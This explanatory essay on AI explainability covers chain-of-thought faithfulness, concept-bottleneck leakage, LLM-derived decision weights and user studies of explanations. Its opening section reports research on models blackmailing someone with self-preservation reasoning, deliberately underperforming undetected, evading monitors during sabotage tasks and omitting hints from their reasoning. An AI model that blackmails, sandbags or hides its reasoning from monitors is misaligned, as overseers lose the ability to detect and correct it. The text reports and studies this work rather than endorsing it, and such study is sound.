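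| Where the model referred to the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the answer would miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases. Reading the reasoning as well helps a great deal, but the measured benefit may be too high because the researchers searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it.

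*Lie to Me* (2026) found that how often models acknowledged hints differed widely between model families, and that they acknowledged hints that exerted social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. A model that acknowledges one kind of hint may therefore not acknowledge others. Influences that nobody planted are harder to detect, because researchers don't know in advance what to look for.

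Editing a sentence in a model's reasoning can make that sentence look irrelevant when it isn't, because a replacement that doesn't fit the surrounding text often has no influence on what follows. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied cases in which models decided whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence in the reasoning with one written by hand or taken from another model had almost no effect on average. Replacements that the same model generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail or reporting stopped altogether.

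Sentences about self-preservation, however, had little effect under any of these methods. An overseer would therefore probably be wrong to take such a sentence as the motive for blackmail, though that is the natural reading. Free-text reasoning can mislead by including reasons that had little influence, as well as by leaving reasons out.

Companies nevertheless use this text to watch for misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the text. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes a set of evaluations to measure it. A text can be useful for monitoring without being a complete explanation. If a model writes that it plans to sabotage a test, an overseer can stop it without knowing everything that influenced the plan.

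This kind of evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better able to control what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

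When evaluators pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI says the findings rest largely on tests like these, in which people instruct the model to evade its monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The results therefore show what Astra can conceal when told to, but they don't measure how often it conceals anything in normal use.

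They still limit what an overseer can infer from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. If a model can leave out a plan it is carrying out, harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that there is no plan. OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

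## What the network still decides when it fills in the record

Even when ordinary code applies the rule in a decision record, a network usually supplies at least some of the entries. It may have read the offers, estimated the scores, or inferred the weights from something the company wrote.

### How wrong an entry has to be

In the delivery example, offer B won with a total of 6.4 against 6.0 for C, and the $500 budget ruled out A. The table shows how large an error in a single entry would have to be to make another offer the right choice.

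| Entry | Recorded value | Another offer should have won if the true value is | That offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cost | 620 | 500 or less | A |
| B's cost | 450 | above 500 | C |
| B's speed | 6 | below 5.33 | C |
| B's low emissions | 7 | below 6 | C |
| C's speed | 4 | above 4.67 | C |
| Weight of speed | 0.6 | below 0.5 | C |

If B's speed score is too high by more than 0.67, C should have won. The record doesn't show this error, because the sum is correct either way. Smaller errors can also add up. If B's speed score is 0.4 too high and C's is 0.3 too low, the difference between the totals is wrong by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is more than B's lead. If the errors in all four scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and we have no other information about the offers, there is about a 35% chance that C is really better.

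Misreading a constraint can eliminate an option. If A's price of 620 includes a refundable deposit of 150, A costs 470 and should win with a score of 7.8. A network that missed the word "refundable" would exclude the best offer, and the record would show only that A was over budget.

Omissions are harder to notice because they leave no entry to check. If the goods are fragile but nobody listed careful handling as a criterion, every score in the record can be right and the choice still wrong. A missing option can have the same effect. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that a selection rule can rank the available actions but can't supply a missing one. The paper focuses mainly on actions that improve the evidence before a decision, such as asking a question. The value of such an action is the expected improvement in the later choice, minus whatever is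 lost by taking it.

Suppose asking a rail company for an offer is equivalent to losing 0.1 points and has a 30% chance of producing an offer with a total of 7.4, which is 1 point higher than B's. The expected improvement over B is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points, which is more than the 0.1 lost, so the agent should ask. But it will only make this calculation if "ask for another offer" is on its list of actions.

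### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

*Concept bottleneck models* divide the work in a similar way. A network predicts a set of named concepts, and a second part, often a simple rule, makes the decision from those concepts alone. For example, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network that predicts concepts such as bone spurs from an X-ray, and a second part that uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct the entry, and the second part then computes a new grade.

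The network usually gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, which expresses its confidence that the concept applies. This allows *leakage*, where a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose a lender's network scores applicants on "has a stable job", and the rule approves anyone who scores at least 0.85. Two applicants have stable jobs, but the network gives 0.9 to the one from a rich district and 0.8 to the one from a poor district. According to the record, the lender refused the second applicant because of doubts about her job, but the difference in scores came from her address.

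Leakage is especially likely when researchers train both parts together, because the network can then improve the final decision by putting extra information into the scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on arthritis X-rays by giving each model only one concept. If the score contained only that concept, the model should do no better than a rule that uses the concept's true value. The rule's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across ten concepts. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their scores must have contained other information. Models with separately trained parts did about as well as the rule.

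Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage, however. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", before it had any information about the later task. That task was to tell odd digits from even ones in images that included no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both concepts was always no, which is useless for the task. Yet a second network given only the two scores was right 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. How strongly an image resembles a 4 depends on its shape, which is also a clue to which other digit it is.

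A concept's name can be meaningless. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that some models recognised images with over 85% accuracy when their "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. The problem arises when the concept scores are weighted sums of the network's inputs and the final decision is a weighted sum of those scores. Suppose the network turns two inputs, p and q, into the scores p + q and p − q. Half the sum of the scores is p, and half their difference is q. The final step can therefore compute any weighted sum of p and q, whatever the scores are called.

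Even an accurate score may not be based on the feature it names. In heat maps made by Margeloiu and colleagues, the leg was not among the parts of a bird photograph that affected the "leg color" score. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models could score a part of a bird without needing to see it. A network can often guess the colour of a bird's legs from the rest of the bird, as can a person who recognises the species. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that heat maps may not suit these models, so this evidence is weaker than the tests of accuracy.

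### Attempts to stop the leaks

Replacing each score with a yes or no could reduce leakage, but many such answers together can still carry a lot of information. In the lending example, both applicants would get "yes" for a stable job. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also attributes leakage to graded scores. However, ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of input, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

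They also tried giving the network an extra, unnamed score for whatever the named concepts left out. The task was to determine whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the concepts covered only two of the numbers. Someone who knows the signs of two numbers can be sure of the answer half the time and has to guess otherwise. The trained model was almost always right even without the extra score, because its scores for the two covered numbers also encoded information about the third. Adding the extra score didn't help, since it did not reliably come to represent the third number. Making the scores uncorrelated failed too, because uncorrelated numbers can still carry information about each other.

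More recent proposals change the structure of the model. Tapli and colleagues add a step that is not a weighted sum, so the two parts can no longer be reduced to one. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a tree, so each prediction uses only the concepts along its path. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) aims to use fewer concepts in the final step, because long lists of concepts make leakage more likely.

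It is hard to tell whether such remedies work, because leakage doesn't make a model's predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a score for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that a person is male. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measures based on how much more information the scores carry than the true concepts do. But a low result can be misleading. When *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of model, one had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts.

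*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model limited to the list can't recognise reptiles if nobody listed scales. In a test on bird species with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts about as well as the first model. Training also penalised the second model for mistakes it made when given the true values of all the concepts. This encouraged it to use the named concepts, so correcting them still improved its predictions.

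Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most important inputs that each model used to recognise a species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two models without leakage. But the leaky model's extra accuracy probably came largely from the unnamed numbers. A partial explanation may be enough for a birdwatcher, but a refused applicant needs to know whether the decision in her case depended on those numbers.

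Correcting an entry can also make a decision worse. Suppose a network overestimates the speed of every delivery by one point, so the true speed scores are 5 for B and 3 for C. With the true scores, B is still better, by 5.8 to 5.4. If a manager notices and corrects only the error in B's score, B's total falls to 5.8 while C's stays at 6.0, and the rule selects C, the worse offer.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues study this problem in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage. First, the unnamed numbers should contain the relevant information that the named concepts lack. Second, the information about each named concept should be in the part that a correction changes. Verghese and colleagues prove that a correction can increase the error by any amount even if the second condition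 holds exactly and the first almost exactly.

They also found that Espinosa Zarlenga's training method reduces the harm when someone corrects every concept, but not reliably when they correct only some. People will usually correct only some, since a model may have hundreds of concepts. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any single correction that makes the result worse. Combining this penalty with Espinosa Zarlenga's made harmful corrections much rarer and less damaging, but didn't eliminate them.

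### Language models as sources of scores and weights

A company that can't say exactly how much speed matters may ask a language model to choose a weight for it. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable such weights are in two healthcare settings.

In one setting, an outpatient clinic, three agents all running on a small language model played intake staff, a care provider and a scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9. The initial ratings were fairly sensible. When the description of the clinic gave a later time of day and more expected overtime, the agents rated overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher. Each agent also gave more weight than the others did to the criterion associated with its role, in all 12 combinations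 of role and clinic conditions.

The agents then saw each other's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. Afterwards, the expected difference between roles was clear in only three of the 12 combinations and reversed in six. When the agents also exchanged arguments, the difference was clear in one and reversed in three. Averaging the ratings step by step preserved the differences. A company that lets agents debate the weights may therefore lose the differences in priorities that were its reason for using several agents.

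In the other setting, an emergency department, the agents chose one plan from each of a series of pairs. Each plan had an average waiting time and a number of weekly opening hours for a unit that treats minor injuries. Boresta and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and inferred the weights from the choices. The smaller of two models chose the same plan in both orders for only 19% to 26% of the pairs, depending on its role. For the larger model, the figures were 29%, 35% and 61%. In a separate check, the smaller model chose a plan that was worse in both respects in six of 30 cases, always when the better plan came second.

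Waiting times and opening hours clearly helped to predict the choices, beyond the order of presentation, in only two of the six combinations of model and role. In one of these two, the weight on waiting time was still too uncertain to determine the best plan. Two estimates of it were 0.645 and 0.662, and the best plan changes at 0.658, so the best plan was to open the unit for 48 hours a week under one estimate and 56 under the other.

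Boresta and colleagues also looked for the option with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible weights. That option differed from the one chosen using average weights in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and five of six for the emergency department. The method protects against uncertainty within the chosen range, but can't show that the range contains the weights that patients or staff would want.

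The models had between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. The study also didn't compare the agents with real patients or staff. But its checks are easy to repeat with any model. For example, before relying on the scores for B and C, the manager could ask for them several times and in both orders.

A consistent model may still apply the wrong standard. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 500 choices that arise in research, such as whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient. It gave the expected answer in 36.4% of cases, while a much smaller model trained on similar cases did so in 89.4%. The expected answers came from rules the researchers had written, so the result suggests that a general model won't apply a particular organisation's meaning of "sufficient" unless someone defines the term or supplies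 examples. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's judgement was poor.

### Judgements that don't fit the form

Some judgements are hard to divide into criteria, even if every entry is accurate. Suppose fast delivery helps when someone is at the warehouse but hurts when nobody is, because the goods would be left outside. In a weighted sum, though, a higher speed score always raises the total. The company can add a criterion for the combination of speed and someone being there, but ten yes-or-no considerations have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations. An experienced dispatcher may respond to combinations that she could not list in advance.

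Other values may have no common scale. Suppose a manager thinks neither of two routes is better, because one is safer for drivers and the other avoids a nature reserve. If the routes were exactly equal, making the safer one a dollar cheaper would make it better, but she may reasonably deny that a dollar settles the choice. The philosopher Joseph Raz treats this pattern as the sign that values can't be measured against each other. A weighted sum can't represent it, since one total is always higher than, lower than or equal to the other. A record could show that the criteria don't settle the choice, along with the name of the person who made it.

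A network may also rely on something that people have no concept for, such as a pattern in X-rays that no radiologist has described. Leaving it out of the record may make the decisions less accurate, and including it in the score for a familiar concept is leakage. Automated searches for concepts don't fully solve the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that they need concepts that can be put into words, and that the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. It would be more honest to give the pattern its own line in the record, labelled as unexplained, so a reader could at least see how much it contributed.

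### Whether a readable model performs worse

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that it is often possible to get a model people can read without giving up accuracy. Her claim is strongest for data that already consists of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of convictions. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts.

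Later evidence suggests that the loss depends largely on how complete the concept list is. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reported errors comparable to those of unrestricted networks. Some of that performance could have come from leakage. But in Margeloiu and colleagues' X-ray tests with all ten concepts, joint training reduced the error only from 0.44 to 0.42. With the true concept values, the error was 0.16, so most of the error came from the network's reading of the X-rays rather than from the limits of the ten concepts.

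The bird test with 22 concepts shows how large the loss of accuracy can be when important concepts are missing. Tapli and colleagues describe a systematic accuracy gap between concept bottleneck models and ordinary classifiers using the same image data. They try to narrow it by training the second part of the bottleneck model to imitate an ordinary classifier. A lender that already has an applicant's income, debt and missed payments has little reason to expect a large loss, because its case is closer to Rudin's example. An agent that has to judge from a supplier's emails whether the supplier is reliable is closer to the bird test.

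### Where an explanation can stop

Someone might reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and that people can't explain their perceptions either. A loan officer may recognise a forged signature without being able to say how. If we accept her word, it seems unfair to reject a network's score because nobody can explain it.

The reply is right that a record doesn't need an explanation for every entry. But we accept the officer's word partly because we can check it. We can ask a colleague to look at the signature, compare it with a genuine one, or find out how often she has been right before. People also largely agree on what counts as a signature or a red wing, whereas a network's score for "leg color" may depend on something other than the leg. The comparison with people therefore supports ending the explanation at entries that someone can check independently, but gives less support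 to ending it at a score such as "reliability: 6" if nobody has said what would make it 5.

An entry needs its own explanation if a plausible error in it would change the decision and nobody can check it in another way. By this standard, the speed score for A needs none, because A's price already rules A out. The scores for B and C matter, but the manager can check them. If they come from guaranteed delivery times, she can read the contracts. If a network estimated them from the suppliers' past behaviour, she can compare its earlier estimates with actual delivery times. An entry that may hide a forbidden factor, such as an applicant's district, needs an explanation even if it is usually accurate.

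Circuit analysis could sometimes explain a single score. This is a smaller task than explaining a whole decision, and the question can be precise, such as whether the network uses the applicant's district when it scores her job. If the district is a separate input, an engineer can change it and see whether the score moves. Looking inside the network is more useful when the engineer can't vary the factor separately, as with the colour of a bird's legs in a photograph or hints about a person's background in a letter.

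The result may be uncertain, because several circuits can fit the same behaviour and researchers have explained few complex tasks this way. People also name the features in a circuit, and a named feature can leak other information too. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that researchers studying language models look for features that respond to a single concept, which is close to the condition that information about a concept should stay in its own place. An engineer who finds a feature called "stable employment" behind the job score still has to test whether it also carries information about the district.

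Even a complete circuit would explain only how the network produced the score. It could show that B's 6 for speed came from the supplier's delivery record, but the manager would still have to compare the score with actual deliveries to find out whether it should have been 5.

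## What people can do with each kind of explanation

The same record can be much more useful to one manager than to another. One notices that a score of 6 doesn't fit a supplier's late deliveries, while the other finds the record clear and approves the order. Researchers can test how well an explanation works by giving it to some people, withholding it from others, and setting both groups the same task.

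### Four tasks for a reader

In a *prediction* task, people study explanations of a system and then say what it will do with new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends measuring their accuracy and the time they take. In *error detection*, people look for the system's mistakes. Their *recall* is the share of those mistakes that they find, and their *precision* is the share of their reports that identify a real mistake.

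People can also try to say what would change an outcome. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar task, in which people propose fixes for a model's errors and researchers count how many work. The applicant refused by the first toy network could be asked what would have led to approval. If she says an income of 44, anyone can confirm her answer by running the network. If she says eight years at her address, she has misunderstood the decision.

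*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the delivery agent picks the best offer in 80 of 100 cases, and a manager approves or rejects each choice.

| | Right choices approved (of 80) | Wrong choices approved (of 20) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| With an explanation | 76 | 16 | 80 |
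| Approving everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

When approvals rise from 74 to 92, the manager judges more cases correctly, but she stops four wrong choices instead of ten. She would judge just as many cases correctly if she approved everything unread. In a study that counted only approvals, the rise might still look like a success.

Satisfaction and trust are easier to measure because a questionnaire is enough. But a good explanation of a bad system should lower people's trust in it, so a rise in trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. What people say about a system can also differ from how they use it.

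### Visible weights and lay readers

The most thorough test of visible weights is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 lay people. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model, a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every group, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

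People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. On ordinary apartments, participants' adjustments to the model's predictions made those predictions less accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for this apartment is $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this inflated prediction less than people who didn't, even though they could see the bathroom weight that inflated it. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, had the same result. For a less extreme, real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did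 not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harmful effect of the weights disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't see the warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less, but there was no significant difference among those who did see it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

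They also suggest a second cause, which is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who knew the two weights guessed accurately and so started from a figure that was too high. The others wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, and started lower. Being good at predicting a system may make a person worse at correcting it. Guessing first can't be the whole cause, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, where participants didn't have to guess.

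The third experiment also measured *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one, or when the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a human expert.

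People who saw all eight weights were worse than the other groups at predicting the model's output. So even eight numbers can overwhelm lay readers, and large networks have billions of weights. But the experiments covered only one kind of model and one task, and people may cope better with weights whose meaning they know well.

Participants' stated confidence in a model was a poor indicator of how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the simple visible model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than in the complex hidden one, yet they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

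### Rewards split by type

Some game-playing agents choose the action with the highest expected future reward, and their designers can split that reward into named types. Suppose the expected reward for attacking one fort is 120 points for harming enemies and −10 for harming friends, while for another fort it is 150 and −60. The agent attacks the first fort because its total is 110 rather than 90, and the split shows that the smaller penalty for harming friends made the difference. As in a decision record, the parts add up to the total that determines the choice, though networks estimate each part.

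Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this kind of explanation on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. All four groups saw the agent's actions and the score. One group saw nothing else, one also saw bars for six types of reward, one also saw maps of the parts of the game that the agent's estimates were most sensitive to, and one saw both the bars and the maps. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's next attack, then saw what it did, with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

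The group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. During training it had sometimes acted at random, which included attacking its own side, and it still expected penalties for such attacks after the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the bars.

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. No group's predictions improved over the session, and on some surprising decisions every group did no better than chance. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. In one of these cases, simply assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy gave the right answer, while people with more information tried to combine all of it. People with both explanations also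 ran out of time more often, with 17 timeouts against 10 in the other three groups combined.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked people to judge which rewards an agent cared about more. Splitting the reward by type improved their answers in both Pacman and a driving simulation. Adding a summary of the agent's typical behaviour did not improve their answers further overall, though it seemed to help in the driving simulation when the agent valued two rewards almost equally. Even then, people were right only about 55% of the time. Split rewards seem more useful for learning what an agent values than for predicting its next move.

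### A search tree read by gamers

Researchers at Oregon State University have studied a fuller account of an agent's choices in *Tug of War*, a strategy game they built for the research. Two players buy buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes towards the enemy's bases. Before each round, the agent lists promising purchases, predicts what would follow from each if the opponent replied well, and estimates its chance of winning. It then makes the purchase with the highest estimate. The resulting *search tree* is close to a decision record that ordinary code uses to make the choice, so its faults lie mainly in the entries that networks supply.

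*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) found that participants could use such explanations to show that some of the agent's predictions were false. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then measured how many faults people could find. Its 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but no training in AI. They watched the agent lose a game and examined its search tree at two points, which together contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow.

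All participants saw the same five of the 20 purchases the agent had considered, with their predicted outcomes. But 33 followed a review procedure adapted from US Army debriefings. They wrote down what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change, then worked through the tree one row at a time. The other 32 wrote down only what the agent had done and searched the tree as they liked.

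| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

The procedure clearly helped, but since everybody had the tree, the experiment doesn't show how much the tree helped. Even the better group missed more than three quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had exaggerated some of them because people in pilot tests rarely noticed them. The low precision is harder to interpret, because the researchers told participants to report anything they considered a problem but counted only the ten known faults as correct.

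This study gives another reason to be careful with questionnaires. People who followed the procedure spent significantly more time on the task but did not report significantly more time pressure.

### What engineers find

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), Lam, Lin and colleagues gave the *Tug of War* tree to three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers. The agent's search covers up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 sequences of moves, so the interface first shows only the best one and lets the user open others. The five spent about four hours together studying games the agent had lost, looking for points just before its estimated chance of winning fell suddenly.

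They found that the agent wrongly predicted that a base would regain health, that the enemy would have units no building could have produced, and that a purchase in one lane would change the number of troops in the other. The errors also suggested repairs, such as more training on situations with badly damaged bases. Engineers need this kind of result, but the people who found the flaws had built the system, and nobody tried the same task without the tree.

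Engineers can also benefit from information that hinders lay people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by looking at the model's weights and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to study the weights and were looking for a weakness, while the participants had to price one apartment after another. *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) describes how an explanation helped researchers at Oregon State see that a network meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on a letter "R" that marked the right side of the image.

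Results for one group may not carry over to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an explanation interpretability researchers understand may be unclear to experts in the subject of the decision, and vice versa.

### Justified choices

In *A Study on Justifications for Choices*, Nunes, Miles and colleagues (2012) asked 100 people to choose one of five New York hotels and explain why they had chosen it and rejected each of the others. The answers fell into six types. Some people named one critical attribute, one main reason, or several points on one side only. Others weighed pros and cons, said an option failed a minimum requirement, or said another was better in every respect.

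The type of explanation depended on the choice. Most people who took the cheapest hotel (61%) cited only a critical attribute, nearly always the price. Most who chose a slightly more expensive hotel over a close rival (63%) weighed pros and cons. People explaining a rejection usually compared the rejected hotel with their choice, which fits Miller's finding that explanations are contrastive.

Nunes and colleagues plausibly assume that people expect to receive the kinds of explanation they themselves give. But the researchers asked participants for reasons good enough to convince a friend to accept the hotel. Someone who wants to check a choice may also need to know the disadvantages, which someone trying to persuade them would leave out.

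*Evaluating our Approach with a User Study* tested a system whose explanations follow these patterns. Thirty-five participants each described the mobile phone they wanted, and the system chose one from 191 models. The participants rated the choice on seven-point scales before and after reading the explanation.

| Average rating | Before | After | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system made good choices | 5.97 | 6.09 | no |
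| The system is trustworthy | 5.86 | 6.03 | no |
| This is the best choice for me | 5.43 | 5.80 | yes |

Only 26% said they would have chosen that phone themselves, so their high ratings are weak evidence that the system had found the best phone for them. The explanation raised their confidence further. Their reliance may still have been justified, because the system may have noticed phones that people had overlooked. But the study didn't test whether participants could spot a bad choice.

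Many participants also misread the short explanations. When the explanation for choosing a phone was "because of its brand", they thought brand was the only factor. One participant, who gave lower ratings after the explanation, had found a real fault in it. It cited an attribute that she had told the system to ignore and that had not affected the final choice. Her response would count as a failure if high ratings were a study's only aim.

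Participants also compared explanations from three methods. They gave the highest average ratings to one that lists an option's main advantages and disadvantages, although, according to the study, such a list doesn't explain the choice. They gave the lowest ratings to a method whose more complex explanations they had to read more than once. Ratings could also differ when two methods selected the same attributes but worded them differently.

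### Concepts, activations and circuits

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) let people change the concepts a model uses to make its prediction, so they could see what would alter the result. When lay people worked with accurate models, nearly 75% of their changes added or removed a concept, and they later remembered the concepts better. Experts split their changes almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features, but said they gave little weight to the model's predictions.

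Both groups made fewer changes over time. The researchers think participants were learning how the model behaved, though they can't entirely rule out that participants lost interest. The method also depends on people thinking of useful changes to try.

Studies that show people a language model's internal workings are newer. *Neural Transparency* (2025) gave non-experts a visualisation of how their instructions to a chatbot affected its activations. Participants liked the visualisation and trusted the system more afterwards, but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The researchers regard this lack of increased confidence as a good sign, because the display did not give people an inflated sense of control. However, trust rose without any sign that people understood the system well enough to predict its behaviour.

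Circuits may also be less useful for finding errors, because a reader can't find a model's mistake in a circuit that doesn't make it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compared circuits with the small language model GPT-2 on the task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring some omitted components to one circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on correct answers. An engineer may therefore need a longer description to understand a model's errors than to understand its correct answers.

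### Comparing circuits with decision records

No study seems to have given one group a circuit and another a decision record for the same choice, then set both groups the same tasks. Existing results can't replace such a study, because pricing apartments, predicting attacks and rating phones differ in difficulty and in what counts as success. A fair comparison would also need a group with neither explanation, and some decisions that are wrong even though their explanations look reasonable.

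There is also little evidence on how well people can review the records of language-model agents. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of such agents, says that a reviewer needs to see the relevant evidence, the proposed action and any unresolved uncertainty, and needs the authority to pause or reject the action. It leaves to future research how to keep the review from becoming so burdensome that people do it only as a formality.

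In the *Tug of War* study, Khanna and colleagues gave participants 10 to 40 minutes for each decision, and even those with a review procedure found less than a quarter of the faults. At 10 minutes each, an overseer could review 48 decisions in an eight-hour day, while an autonomous agent may make that many in a few minutes.
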